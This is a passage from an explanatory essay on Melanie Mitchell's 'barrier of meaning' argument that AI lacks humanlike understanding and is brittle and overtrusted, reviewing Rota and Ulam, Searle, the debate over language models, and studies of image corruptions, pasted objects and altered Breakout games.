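# Melanie Mitchell's "barrier of meaning" argument: why AI without understanding is brittle, exploitable and too easily trusted

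## The 2018 op-ed, the 2019 book and the argument they make

The "barrier of meaning" is the gap between processing an input and understanding the situation it describes. The phrase comes from the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota, who used it in 1986. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell took it up in a New York Times op-ed, *Artificial Intelligence Hits the Barrier of Meaning* (2018), and again in a book, *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* (2019). She argued that artificial intelligence (AI) systems do not understand what they process the way people do, and so make errors that are hard to foresee and easy to provoke. She worried far more that people would rely on such systems anyway than that machines would outsmart humanity.

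### Mitchell and the forecasts she was answering

Mitchell came to AI through the study of analogy. According to SuperSummary's *Artificial Intelligence*, a study guide to her book, she moved into computer science because of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the 1979 book by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, and became his graduate student. Mitchell's *Curriculum Vita* dates her doctorate under him, at the University of Michigan, to 1990. Her dissertation was on Copycat, a program that makes creative analogies "in an idealized world", according to Macmillan's *Melanie Mitchell*, her publisher's page about her. She was a professor of computer science at Portland State University from 2004 to 2020. When she wrote the op-ed and the book, she was also an external professor at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico, where she has been a professor since 2020. So she had spent some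 thirty years trying to program the abilities she finds missing in AI, such as forming abstract concepts and seeing one situation as like another. That gives her authority on how hard they are, and perhaps also a stake in the view that intelligence depends on them.

The book opens with a meeting at Google in 2014, where Hofstadter told a room of engineers that AI terrified him. He feared that the human qualities he valued most would turn out to be easy to mechanize, not that machines would be hostile. Mitchell felt that AI systems still lacked essential parts of human thinking. According to SuperSummary, she wrote the book because this impression didn't match the popular talk of imminent human-level AI.

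Mitchell (2019), *Artificial Intelligence Hits the Barrier of Meaning*, the open reprint of the op-ed, gives two examples of that talk. Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Facebook, said in 2015 that within five to ten years his company would make its AI "better than human level at all of the primary human senses", among which he counted language and general cognition. Shane Legg, the chief scientist of Google's AI company DeepMind, predicted that AI would pass human level in the mid-2020s. Mitchell answered that she had worked in the field for decades, had watched similar predictions fail, and was "certain" these would fall short as well.

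Mitchell's slides for a talk on the same theme, *Artificial Intelligence and the Barrier of Meaning*, cite earlier predictions. In 1958 The New York Times reported that the US Navy expected the perceptron, an early learning machine, to walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would do any work a man can do. Two years later his colleague Marvin Minsky predicted that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be solved within a generation.

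Failures like these are a weak reason for caution. Simon's mistake in 1965 is little evidence of whether a quite different technique will work sixty years later. The new deadlines have also arrived. Zuckerberg's ten years ran out in November 2025, and whether he was right depends a good deal on what one counts. In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026), Mitchell credited AI systems with gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and then asked why such systems sometimes fail at elementary-school problems. Her case has to rest on how the systems work and what they lack, with only some support from the forecasters' record.

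### Neural networks, training data and language models

Most of the systems that Mitchell criticizes are neural networks, programs built from many simple units that loosely imitate brain cells. In her book, she explains them with the example of reading handwritten digits. The units form layers, and the first layer receives the brightness of each pixel in an image. Each unit in the next layer multiplies every number it receives by a weight, the strength of that connection, and adds up the results. It then turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1 and passes it to the layer above. The last layer has one unit for each digit, and the unit with the highest output gives the network's answer. "Deep learning" means using networks with several layers between input and output. The lower layers respond to simple features such as light and dark regions, while the higher ones can learn to respond to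 more abstract patterns.

A separate program sets the network's weights automatically. It shows the network an example, compares the network's answer with the right one and uses an algorithm called back-propagation to work out which weights to change and by how much. It repeats this for each example in a very large collection, called the training data. The resulting weights give mostly right answers on examples like those in the collection. The procedure rewards only right answers, without checking what in the image the network relied on to reach them, and much of the dispute over Mitchell's argument stems from this.

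A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Given the words "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he…", an example from the Yale Review essay, the model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. After good training, "deserved" gets a high probability and "grapes" a very low one. At each step, the training program adjusts the weights to make the word that really came next more probable. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had about 175 billion weights, and its successors are probably larger. To turn such a model into a chatbot like ChatGPT or Claude, developers train it further, partly on the judgements of human workers who compare several of its answers and pick the best.

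ChatGPT came out in 2022. The systems Mitchell was writing about in 2018 were mostly narrow. A network that labelled photographs could not translate, and a program that played Go could do nothing else. Mitchell acknowledges the change. "Now we're in a new era of AI," she told Science News in *Why large language models aren’t headed toward humanlike understanding*, distinguishing the generative AI of the 2020s from the deep learning of the 2010s. But according to SuperSummary, she also maintains in the preface she added to her book in 2025 that the newer systems use the same basic mechanisms with far more data and computing power. If that is right, her argument about the older networks may apply to chatbots too. It doesn't apply automatically, because she also has to show that more data and computing power would not be enough.

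### The two texts

The op-ed appeared on 5 November 2018. A month earlier, the Santa Fe Institute had held a three-day workshop on the barrier of meaning. Mitchell had won a US National Science Foundation grant for the workshop, and she later wrote about it in the magazine of the main American AI society. The journal *Information* reprinted the op-ed on 5 February 2019, in a special issue on whether the "singularity", the supposed moment when AI overtakes human intelligence, is a fallacy or a great opportunity.

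The wording of the two versions differs only slightly. In The New York Times, Mitchell describes the challenge of humanlike intelligence as "greatly underestimated" and calls whether AI will ever crash the barrier "the most important question". The reprint changes "greatly" to "vastly" and narrows the second phrase to the most important question "concerning AI". It also has a list of twelve references and an abstract. The abstract is useful because it states Mitchell's view of larger networks more directly than the article does.

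After the forecasts, the short op-ed gives examples of failure, including a phone that transcribed "bareheaded" as "bear headed" and stickers that make a vision system misread a stop sign. Mitchell then argues that the programs fail because they do not understand what they process, and she turns to human cognition for a remedy. Her warning about trust takes up a single paragraph near the end.

Farrar, Straus and Giroux published Mitchell's *Artificial Intelligence* on 15 October 2019, and the New York Times ran a second op-ed by her, on superintelligence, in November. The book has a prologue and sixteen chapters in five parts. Part I tells the history of the field and explains neural networks. The next three parts cover vision, game-playing and language, and Part II closes with a chapter on trustworthy and ethical AI. The three chapters of Part V, "The Barrier of Meaning", cover understanding,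 attempts to give machines knowledge, abstraction and analogy, and Mitchell's answers to general questions about the future of AI. The book therefore discusses the barrier only after some thirteen chapters on what AI programs do and where they fail, whereas the 2018 op-ed had only a few paragraphs of examples.

A paperback edition of Mitchell's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) came out on 2 September 2025 with a new preface. According to SuperSummary, Mitchell acknowledges in the preface that chatbots can do things with language and images that earlier systems could not, such as answer commonsense questions about an unfamiliar story. She adds that they still make things up, are swayed by suggestion and are fooled by inputs designed to mislead them.

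### The argument in six premises

Mitchell did not number her claims. Taken apart, they come to six.

1. Current AI systems lack humanlike understanding. They "sorely lack the essence of human intelligence", Mitchell writes, and by this essence she means grasping the meaning of the situations we experience. People do it with the help of common sense, which is everyday knowledge of how the world works and of what others want and are likely to do. They also form abstract concepts and make analogies, and so can adapt what they know to a new case.

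2. The systems are brittle, and people can fool them. They are "unreliable in decidedly unhuman-like ways". Brittleness means making errors, hard to predict in advance, when inputs differ from the training data. Attackers can exploit the same weakness with adversarial examples, inputs that they alter in a way people ignore or do not notice so that the system gives a wrong answer.

3. The lack of understanding explains the failures. It "renders these programs susceptible to unexpected errors and undetectable attacks".

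4. Larger networks and more data will not cure the lack by themselves. In the abstract of the reprint they are "not likely to unlock" the barrier. Mitchell wants the field to take a step back from "ever bigger networks" and return to the study of intelligence as such, including our own.

5. People will trust the systems too much. The fear is that "we will trust them too much and give them too much autonomy" without being fully aware of their limits. A short name for this is overtrust: relying on a system, or letting it act on its own, beyond what its reliability warrants.

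6. Overtrust is therefore the chief danger, ahead of superintelligence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an intellect much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. Mitchell calls overtrust "the most dangerous aspect of AI systems". She backs this with a remark by the AI researcher Pedro Domingos, that the real problem with computers is that "they're too stupid and they've already taken over the world".

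Mitchell makes several of these claims in both a stronger and a weaker form. Her stronger claim about brittleness is in the op-ed, where she writes that programs can fail when a situation differs from their training "even in a small degree". In a passage from the book, reproduced in Goodreads' *Artificial Intelligence Quotes*, she writes that they fail when the input "varies too much" from the examples they learned from. Hardly anyone would dispute the weaker claim, but only the stronger one would set machines apart from people, who also do badly when circumstances change enough.

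Mitchell also softened her causal claim. In the op-ed, she stated without qualification that the lack of understanding makes programs fail. Two years later, in *On Crashing the Barrier of Meaning in Artificial Intelligence*, Mitchell (2020) wrote that it "may underlie" the limits on how general and reliable AI systems are, which leaves room for other causes.

The op-ed ranks the dangers of AI without a time limit, while the book's ranking covers only the near term. In the passage on Goodreads, Mitchell writes that superintelligence should be far down any list of "near-term worries" and that excessive autonomy is the most worrisome thing about AI "in the short term". Someone who expects superintelligence in thirty years, and thinks it the gravest problem humanity will ever face, could agree with the book and still reject the op-ed. In the book, Mitchell also expects overtrust because we read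 human qualities into AI systems and so overestimate how far we can rely on them.

A reader can accept some of the six claims without accepting the others. The warning about overtrust requires only that the systems fail in ways their users don't expect. A hospital that depends on an unreliable diagnostic program is in trouble whatever causes the errors, so a reader who finds "understanding" too vague to explain anything can still accept the warning. The diagnosis that these systems lack understanding adds a prediction. If that lack causes the errors, engineers who fix one kind of error should keep finding new ones, and a bigger network should not eliminate them.

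Mitchell's ranking of overtrust above superintelligence as a danger also depends on her view that superintelligence is remote. In the op-ed, she bases that view on the claims that present systems lack understanding and that scale alone is unlikely to supply it. If scale did supply it, the ranking would lose its main support, even if people went on trusting unreliable machines.

Mitchell has since kept the core of the argument but worded it more carefully. In The Yale Review she grants that language models improve "dramatically" at producing language as their size and training data grow, and that they often seem to understand it. She still denies that they understand it as humans do. She writes that today's systems perform extremely well "until, often unexpectedly, they don't", and that this unevenness "arguably" results from limits intrinsic to language models.

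## What "understanding" and "meaning" mean in the argument

In her op-ed for The New York Times, Mitchell writes that AI programs do not understand their inputs and outputs "in any humanlike way", which is a weaker claim than saying they understand nothing at all. How much her argument can prove depends on what that phrase covers. Part of the answer is in the essay from which she took the term "barrier of meaning", where two mathematicians discuss a key.

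### Rota, Ulam and the key

Stanislaw Ulam was a Polish-American mathematician who helped design the hydrogen bomb and invented the Monte Carlo method, which estimates an answer by random sampling. He died in 1984, and two years later his friend Rota published an essay in his memory. The version in Rota's book *Indiscrete Thoughts*, *The barrier of meaning* (Rota, 1997), presents Ulam's views on AI as remarks he made in conversation.

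Patrick Durusau's blog post *The Barrier of Meaning* (2014) reproduces the central passage. Ulam proposes a game in which he and Rota write a dictionary of common words, with definitions explicit enough for a programmer to use. He takes a key from his pocket and tells Rota that nobody could see it was a key, however long they stared, without already knowing something about how people use keys. Then he points to a man going past in a car and asks how Rota knows that he is looking at a passenger and not just at a man. Ulam says that anyone who tries to define "key" or "passenger" precisely ends up describing a role that a thing has in some context, and that the word has no meaning without that context.

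Ulam concluded that the AI researchers of his day had made a logical mistake. A camera records how much light arrives from each direction. It would make the same record of a key and a scrap of metal of the same shape, and nearly the same record of a passenger and a driving instructor in the same seat. An object is a key because of how it relates to locks, doors and people who want to keep others out, and even a camera with a better lens would not record those relations. Ulam held that human beings always perceive roles, while AI researchers wanted to build machines that see by imitating cameras, "perhaps with some feedback thrown in", an approach he called "bound to fail".

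Ulam was right that an image alone isn't enough to determine a thing's role, but a machine might still learn the role from another source. Networks that label photographs learn from labels people supplied, so they pick up a little human usage. A language model learns from an enormous record of what people have written about keys. Ulam requires only some earlier familiarity with how people use keys. He does not say whether reading about them is enough or whether one has to have opened a door, and researchers were still arguing about that forty years later. Rota himself wondered "whether or when" AI would crash the barrier.

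The example of the key reflects a broader view. Robert Tragesser (1998), explaining Rota to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, traced Rota's emphasis on the word "as" to the philosopher Martin Heidegger. On this view, nothing has a single identity. Paul Erdős is one thing as a mathematician, another as a nomad and another as a man who worries about his digestion, and the object in Ulam's pocket is a key only as something that opens a lock. Rota and Ulam thought about words in the same way. In a conversation printed in Los Alamos Science (1987), Rota remarks that logicians treat "but" as the same as "and". Ulam objects that the meaning is entirely different and suggests the definition "a disappointment in probability". A speaker who says "but" is warning listeners that what they now expect did not happen. For Rota and Ulam, then, the meaning of a thing or a word is the part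 it plays in what people are doing and expecting.

### Mitchell's own account

Mitchell is more interested in what people must have in their heads to keep track of such roles. One example in her slides is walking a dog, which normally involves a person, a dog, a leash and a pavement. Her pictures depart from this, and the most extreme shows someone walking a dog from a car. That picture lacks most of the usual visual features, but people see at once what is happening, and that it is slightly absurd, because they know what a dog walk is for. Ulam's key would also work as an example. A plastic hotel key card looks nothing like a metal key, but a guest who knows what keys do can easily treat it as one. Mitchell's term for recognizing the same role in something that looks different is "analogy."

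Analogy draws on other knowledge, which the slides list as an intuitive grasp of physics, biology and psychology, a vast knowledge of the world, and mental models of cause and effect. Mitchell (2023), in *AI’s challenge of understanding the world*, a column for the journal *Science*, gives most weight to the mental models, which she writes reflect what causes events and not merely which events go together. For example, a falling barometer goes together with rain, but someone who knows the cause understands that pushing the needle back up will not stop the rain. Mental models also let people ask what would have happened if they had not stopped the car in time, which they could not read directly from a record of past journeys.

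All of these abilities come in degrees. A four-year-old has less common sense than an adult, and most adults understand dogs better than tax law. Mitchell's account therefore fits poorly with the word "barrier", which suggests a line with understanding on one side and none on the other. Even in the op-ed she asks how machines might "more deeply" understand the situations they face. Her first premise is easier to defend as the claim that present systems have these abilities to a much lesser degree than people do, and that the shortfall matters.

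### The Santa Fe workshop and the "jump" test

The Santa Fe Institute's announcement of the October 2018 workshop describes the barrier of meaning as "a belief about humans versus machines". Thirty participants came, from AI, robotics, developmental psychology, animal behaviour, philosophy and other fields. As Mitchell (2020), in *On Crashing the Barrier of Meaning in AI*, reports, all of them shared the intuition behind that belief. The workshop was therefore no independent test of it. But they also found "understanding" and "meaning" ill-defined, and instead of proposing a definition they listed correlates, features that accompany understanding in people and other animals. The main ones were these:

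- Core knowledge is what people and animals are born with or acquire very early. It includes how objects behave and affect one another, the idea that events have causes, and, in people, a basic sense of what others are thinking.
- Abstraction lets them carry what they have learned over to quite different situations, often after only a few examples. Researchers usually train and test a machine-learning system on examples of the same kind.
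- Active learning means looking for information and letting each finding guide the next search.
- Causal models represent how the parts of a situation bring about changes in one another, so that one can predict what an action will do.
- Metacognition is a model of one's own thinking. People use it to notice that they need more information and to work out where, or from whom, to get it.
- Embodiment is the hypothesis that understanding requires a body acting in the world. One piece of evidence is that children seem to grasp other people's goals only once they can reach for things themselves. Mitchell notes that the idea remains controversial.

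A developmental psychologist at the meeting gave an example of how much human learning differs from the usual training of a network. Much of machine learning theory assumes that the examples are drawn independently from one fixed source. Mothers talking to babies, however, unknowingly exaggerate, favouring speech sounds close to the boundary between one sound and another, and babies seem to pay more attention to these edge cases than to ordinary speech.

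Some of the correlates are abilities, which an examiner can look for in what a system does. Embodiment, however, is a fact about how a system is built, and if understanding required it, no chatbot could understand anything, however well it performed. Mitchell does not go that far. She writes in her slides that humanlike concepts "may require" a body and childlike learning, which makes embodiment a guess about how a machine could acquire understanding, not part of what the word means. The method is also biased, because the participants drew their list from living things, so a machine that worked quite differently would look deficient on it from the start.

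One participant made the list more concrete by suggesting a test of whether a robot understands "jump". The robot should jump when told to, though a toy could do this if its maker linked the sound of the word to one movement. It should also be able to point to others who are jumping, which requires applying the word to bodies other than its own. It should then act out a jump with two fingers, which requires analogy because the fingers stand for legs but move quite differently. Lastly, it should jump without hitting the ceiling, and gently if people are near. The instruction mentions neither the ceiling nor the people, so the robot needs common sense about objects and people to allow for them.

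This was a hypothesis put forward in discussion. An engineer who knew the tasks beforehand could program each one separately, and the test would then measure the engineer's foresight, so the examiner has to hold back some variations, such as making a puppet jump or jumping in a small boat. With that change, the test captures Mitchell's notion of understanding well, because someone who understands "jump" will do something sensible in a case that nobody prepared them for.

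### Searle's Chinese room and consciousness

The best-known argument that computers do not understand is quite different from Mitchell's. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man looks up the characters by their shapes and passes back the characters the rulebook gives as a reply. His answers are so good that the people outside take him for a native speaker, yet he understands none of it. Searle argued that a computer running a program does nothing more than this man, and concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

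The answers in this story have to be perfect because Searle wanted to show that no behaviour, however good, proves understanding. His argument therefore doesn't depend on whether AI systems make mistakes. Mitchell, by contrast, infers a lack of understanding from the mistakes systems make in situations that are new to them, so a system that coped reliably with new situations would be evidence against her argument.

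*The barrier of meaning*, a blogger's post about Mitchell's book, rejects Searle's general conclusion but agrees that passing a Turing test does not guarantee understanding. In such a test, a judge converses by text and tries to tell whether the other party is a machine. The blogger argues that a machine without understanding may fool the judge, and that this becomes less likely as the test goes on but never impossible. This view is close to Mitchell's position that longer and harder tests give better evidence of understanding.

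Her claim also doesn't depend on whether machines are conscious. A self-driving car doesn't need to feel anything to predict that a child who has dropped a ball may run after it. Understanding and consciousness are harder to separate for a few words. People know what a tickle is because they have felt one, and some critics of language models argue that understanding the word means connecting it with the sensation. But little of Mitchell's case rests on such words. Her examples concern speech recognition, street signs and translation, where success depends on interpreting the situation correctly.

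### Two camps on language models

The critics' point about tickling comes from *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022), a survey of the dispute published in 2023 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Mitchell wrote it with David Krakauer, an evolutionary theorist and president of the Santa Fe Institute. They say that until a few years earlier, AI researchers generally agreed that their systems did not understand data the way people do, but that language models ended this agreement.

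One camp of researchers thinks that these models do understand language, though not yet at a human level. Conversations with Google's LaMDA persuaded one AI researcher that such systems understand many concepts "in a very real sense". Others in this camp hold that the models capture important aspects of meaning because a concept's meaning comes from its role among other concepts. A model that has learned how "key" relates to "lock", "door" and "lost" would then have captured much of what there is to know about keys. This view is surprisingly close to Ulam's. He also thought that meaning came from roles, but he meant roles in what people do, not relations among words.

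The other camp replies that predicting words has taught the models the form of language without its meaning, since they have no experience of the world that language describes. The philosopher Jacob Browning and the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun wrote in 2022 that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence, even if its training lasted until the heat death of the universe. Another scholar compared the models to libraries, which hold a great deal of knowledge without understanding it. This camp attributes the impression that the models understand to the Eliza effect, the human tendency to credit a machine with understanding at the slightest sign of humanlike behaviour. The effect is named after a very simple 1960s chatbot that fooled people in this way.

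A 2022 survey of 480 researchers in language processing found them evenly split on whether a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense", with 51% agreeing that it could. The question was about what is possible in principle, so someone could agree and still think that GPT-3 understood nothing. Opinion may well have shifted since ChatGPT appeared that same year.

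### A system that passes every test

People who credit the models with understanding rely mainly on tests, and Mitchell's reasons for distrusting tests show much of what she means by "understanding". One of the most respected tests was the Winograd Schema Challenge of 2011. In each item, the test-taker must work out what a pronoun refers to, as in "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Here "they" refers to the councilmen, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", it refers to the demonstrators. Grammar doesn't settle which is meant, so a reader has to know something about councils and protests. Browning and LeCun (2023) report in *Language, Common Sense, and the Winograd Schema Challenge* that the designers argued only a system "thinking in the full-bodied sense" could pass.

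In a 2016 competition to work out what the pronouns in Winograd sentences refer to, the best program got 58% right, hardly better than guessing. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni joked that a technology that can't tell what "it" refers to won't take over the world. Four years later, GPT-3 got nearly 90% right on a set of Winograd sentences, as Mitchell recounts in her column *What Does It Mean for AI to Understand?* (2021). She did not conclude that GPT-3 had common sense, because researchers had already found subtle regularities in the sentences that a statistical model could exploit without what people usually call understanding.

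A clearer case is a test of argument comprehension that Mitchell and Krakauer describe. One item argues that felons should have the vote, since a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. The system must choose whether the statement that grand theft auto is a felony, or the statement that it is not, fits the argument. The language model BERT scored close to human level. Researchers then noticed that words such as "not" in the statements helped to predict the right answer. When they altered the items so that these words no longer predicted the answer, BERT did no better than chance. It had been using a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the data but has nothing to do with following an argument.

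The BERT result is strong evidence because the researchers identified the shortcut and the score collapsed when they removed it. But Mitchell and Krakauer suggest that, for the largest models, any test may contain correlations that allow near-perfect scores without humanlike understanding. They may be right, but if Mitchell could dismiss every good result for that reason, without finding the shortcut, no result could ever count against her. She would be back to Searle's view that behaviour alone can't show understanding.

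Suppose a system passes every test, including the altered arguments, the jump in a boat and any variation an examiner thinks up on the day, but engineers who look inside find an immense web of correlations and nothing like a human concept. If "humanlike understanding" means the ability to cope with new situations, the system has it, and Mitchell's first premise is false of this system. If the phrase means having concepts of the human sort, the premise remains true, but nothing follows about whether the system will make errors, and a warning against trusting it would need other support. Mitchell's argument therefore needs the first meaning, or else separate evidence that systems without humanlike concepts go wrong more often.

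How a system gets its answers still matters, because nobody can test every case and the method is evidence about the untested ones. Two pupils may get the same mark on a familiar exam paper, one by memorizing answers and the other by doing the sums. A teacher who knows which method each pupil used can predict their marks on an unfamiliar paper.

Mitchell and Krakauer ask whether it would still make sense to call a model's correlations "spurious" if they gave it abilities equivalent to human understanding, or abilities that people lack. They suggest that AI may have created "new modes of understanding". Human understanding, as they describe it, needs little data and favours small models with clear causes. For example, astronomers replaced Ptolemy's circles upon circles with Kepler's ellipses, and Newton then explained the planets' motion by gravity. DeepMind's AlphaFold, by contrast, predicts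 protein structures extraordinarily well by exploiting correlations on a scale that no person could manage. Mitchell and Krakauer expect systems like AlphaFold to do better on problems that require huge amounts of stored knowledge, and people to do better where knowledge is scarce but the causal mechanisms are strong.

This concedes a good deal, because the op-ed put machines on the wrong side of a barrier, whereas here they may understand in a way of their own. One of the paper's comparisons is also in tension with the idea that reliability depends on understanding. Critics have long complained that quantum mechanics lets physicists calculate without a conceptual understanding of what is going on, yet those calculations are among the most dependable in science. A defender of Mitchell could answer that the physicists know when the method applies, and that nobody has comparable knowledge about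 language models.

The warning about trust holds up fairly well even if we concede that machines may understand in a nonhuman way. Such a machine will also fail where people don't expect it to, and those who judge it by human signs such as fluent speech will misjudge when it is safe to rely on it. Mitchell's later claims are consistent with this. In her *Science* column she said only that current systems "seem to be lacking" rich internal models of the world. In *The Yale Review* she denied that language models have a humanlike understanding, which leaves room for some other kind.

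### Minsky's objection

Marvin Minsky would have objected to the whole discussion, because he considered terms like "understanding" to be suitcase words, into which people pack many different meanings. In a 1980 reply printed alongside Searle's paper, he wrote that everyday notions such as "believe", "know" and "mean" seem "technically too coarse to support powerful theories". A participant at the Santa Fe workshop similarly argued that those who believe understanding is one general process have an obligation to show that process in data on human cognition and the brain.

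In her report on the workshop, Mitchell grants that "understanding" is ill-defined but says science often works with ill-defined concepts, such as "gene" and "force", which biologists and physicists are still refining. This is a fair answer to anyone who wants a definition before the research starts. But scientists accepted those two concepts because of what they could do with them. Newton tied force to mass and acceleration, which people could measure, and Mendel predicted the proportions of traits in pea plants long before anyone knew what a gene was made of. "Understanding" has no comparable law, and a list of correlates doesn't supply one.

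Much of Mitchell's argument can be made without the word "understanding". One can instead ask whether a system recognizes a familiar concept in an unfamiliar form, whether it can predict the effect of an action it has never seen, and whether it notices when it lacks information. Each ability can be tested separately, and a system may do well on one test and badly on another. Minsky's objection therefore does little to weaken the claim that AI systems fall short of people in these abilities. It is a stronger objection to the claim that lack of understanding explains their errors, because a system with several different weaknesses may make errors for several different reasons.

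## The evidence that AI systems are brittle and easily fooled

Mitchell gives the evidence for her second premise in two paragraphs of her New York Times op-ed. One lists programs that went wrong on inputs unlike their training data. The other describes a problem she calls "even more worrisome", in which a hacker alters an input to make a program get it wrong. She then treats both as signs of the same lack of understanding.

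Accidental errors and deliberate attacks call for different tests. Suppose fog makes a car's vision program misread road signs. An engineer can test the program on photographs of a thousand signs in fog, count the errors and decide whether the rate is acceptable. That rate doesn't measure the risk from someone who designs a sticker to make the program misread a sign, because he will keep trying designs until one works. The program could read 999 of 1,000 foggy signs correctly, and a sticker could still make it misread every one of them.

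The experiments Mitchell cites appeared between 2013 and 2018 and tested programs that are now long out of date, so they show only how the systems of that time behaved. Some of the weaknesses have persisted more than others.

### The bareheaded man and the pig in the pen

Mitchell took her first two examples from her own phone and from Google Translate. Her phone transcribed "bareheaded" as "bear headed" in the sentence "The bareheaded man needed a hat". The two sound exactly alike, so more accurate sound recognition would not have prevented the mistake. A listener can tell which is meant only from the rest of the sentence, and only by knowing why people wear hats. Google Translate rendered "pen" in "I put the pig in the pen" as "stylo", the French word for a writing pen.

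These examples are anecdotes that illustrate a kind of error but don't show how common it was. Mitchell gives one output for each sentence and doesn't say how many similar sentences the programs got right.

They would also be poor tests of a language model in 2026, which should have little trouble connecting a pig with an enclosure or a bare head with a hat. The op-ed has been on the web since 2018, so current models have very probably trained on both sentences and on Mitchell's explanation of the errors. A fairer test would be a new sentence in which the usual association misleads, such as "The pig ate my pen, so I signed in pencil." A program that had only learned to link pigs with enclosures would get it wrong.

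### Photographs in fog, snow and blur

Mitchell also claims that vision programs can fail dramatically when someone changes the lighting or applies a filter. She cites a systematic experiment by Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018), *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*. They took photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures that researchers use to compare image classifiers, and corrupted them in 15 ways, including camera noise, blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. The classifiers could train on ordinary ImageNet pictures but not on these corruptions, because the aim was to test them on something new.

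Hendrycks and Dietterich compared each network with AlexNet, an early deep network. For each kind of corruption, they added up a network's error rates at the five levels and divided the sum by AlexNet's. Averaged over the 15 kinds, with AlexNet at 100, the newer and much deeper ResNet-50 scored 76.7, meaning it made roughly a quarter fewer errors on corrupted pictures. The improvement was larger on clean pictures, where the error rate fell by almost half, from AlexNet's 43.5% to ResNet-50's 23.9%.

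They therefore also measured only the errors that corruption adds. For example, if an old network mislabels 40% of clean pictures and 70% of foggy ones, and a new network mislabels 20% and 50%, the new network makes fewer errors in fog, but fog adds 30 percentage points to both error rates. Similarly, networks from AlexNet to ResNet had come to make fewer errors on corrupted pictures, but when only the added errors were counted, the newer networks did slightly worse than AlexNet. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that these supposedly superhuman classifiers were "decidedly subhuman".

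This supports Mitchell, though she overstates the contrast with people. She writes that such alterations do not affect human recognition "in the slightest", but Hendrycks and Dietterich note that fog often obscures what an object is. Some earlier studies they review are better evidence of a weakness that people don't share. In one, people did better on noisy and blurred pictures than even networks given extra training on such pictures. In another, training networks on one type of blur did not carry over to other types. People who have learned to recognize things through one kind of blur don't have to start again with another.

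Some of the remedies backfired. Removing noise from the pictures beforehand raised ResNet-50's error score from 76.7 to 82.1 (lower is better), apparently because it slightly blurred pictures that had no noise in them. Evening out the contrast instead lowered the score from 76.7 to 74.5. Larger networks did markedly better: one design scored 68.2 in its ordinary version and 62.2 in a much larger one.

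Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) found in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* that a defence against deliberate attacks gave networks substantial protection against ordinary disturbances, even though attackers had already found a way round the defence. A network can therefore become more reliable in bad weather while remaining easy to attack.

These scores don't necessarily apply to the image models of 2025 and 2026, which are far larger and have trained on far more pictures. Larger networks did better in the experiment, which suggests that the newer models will cope better with fog and blur. But a high score on the same test would also mean less now, because the test was meant to present networks with unfamiliar conditions, and a model trained on a large part of the pictures on the web has already seen plenty of snow, fog and bad compression.

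### An elephant in the living room

One of Mitchell's examples concerns object detectors, programs that draw a box around each object in a picture and name it. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) cut an elephant out of one photograph, pasted it into a picture of a living room and moved it about. In many positions the detector missed the elephant, and in one it labeled the elephant a chair. The detector's results for other objects in the room also changed. It no longer detected a cup and a book, and it relabeled a chair as a couch.

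The researchers chose the living room example by hand and acknowledged that it might seem contrived. To find out how common the effect was, they slid pasted objects across 29 pictures in steps of five pixels. At each position they matched the detector's original boxes with new boxes of the same label, and counted the position as disturbed if the average overlap fell below a threshold. At a threshold of 50%, the pasted object disturbed the results in 20.6% of positions. When they left out positions where it covered part of another object, the figure fell to 4.5%. At a threshold of 99%, the figures were 75.6% and 22.4%, but at that level even a slight movement of a box counts.

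The effect Mitchell describes is real, but it was fairly uncommon unless the pasted object covered part of another object. People also find partly covered objects harder to recognize. The pasted pictures also had abrupt edges of a kind that natural photographs lack, which Rosenfeld and colleagues mention as a possible cause. They add that people need more time to recognize objects out of context. Even so, a person who sees an elephant in the living room still recognizes the cup.

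Another of their tests shows more directly how the errors arise. A detector had labelled a partly hidden cat as a zebra. Blanking out everything outside the box around the cat made no difference. When the researchers also blanked out the pixels inside the box that did not belong to the cat, the label changed to "cat". They then filled the area outside the box with random noise, and the label changed to "dog". The label therefore depended partly on pixels outside the animal. Surroundings often help identify an object, since something on a desk is more likely to be a keyboard than a piano, but they can also mislead. When the researchers copied a cow to a spot near a television, the detector labelled the cow's foot a remote control.

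### Video games with small changes

According to the op-ed, programs that play a game at a "superhuman" level are "completely lost" after a slight change, such as a new background colour or a moved paddle. Mitchell cites two papers for this. One of them, *Progressive Neural Networks* (2016), used versions of the video game Pong with added noise, a black or white background, or a shrunken or mirrored picture. It trained networks on one version and then on another, and measured how much the earlier training helped rather than how well the networks played an altered version before training on it.

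The other paper comes closer to her claim. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) used Breakout, a game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. They trained A3C, a well-known game-learning method, on the standard game and then had it play altered versions without further training. One form of A3C received only the picture, while another also received labels for the objects in it. They compared both with their own system, Schema Networks, which learns rules of cause and effect and uses them to plan its moves. The average scores per game were as follows.

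| Version of Breakout | A3C, picture only | A3C, picture and object labels | Schema Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard game | no figure | no figure | 36.3 |
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.6 | 11.1 | 41.4 |
| Wall in the middle | 9.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| Bricks that reappear at random | 6.8 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| Three balls and no bricks | −39.4 | −17.5 | −0.1 |

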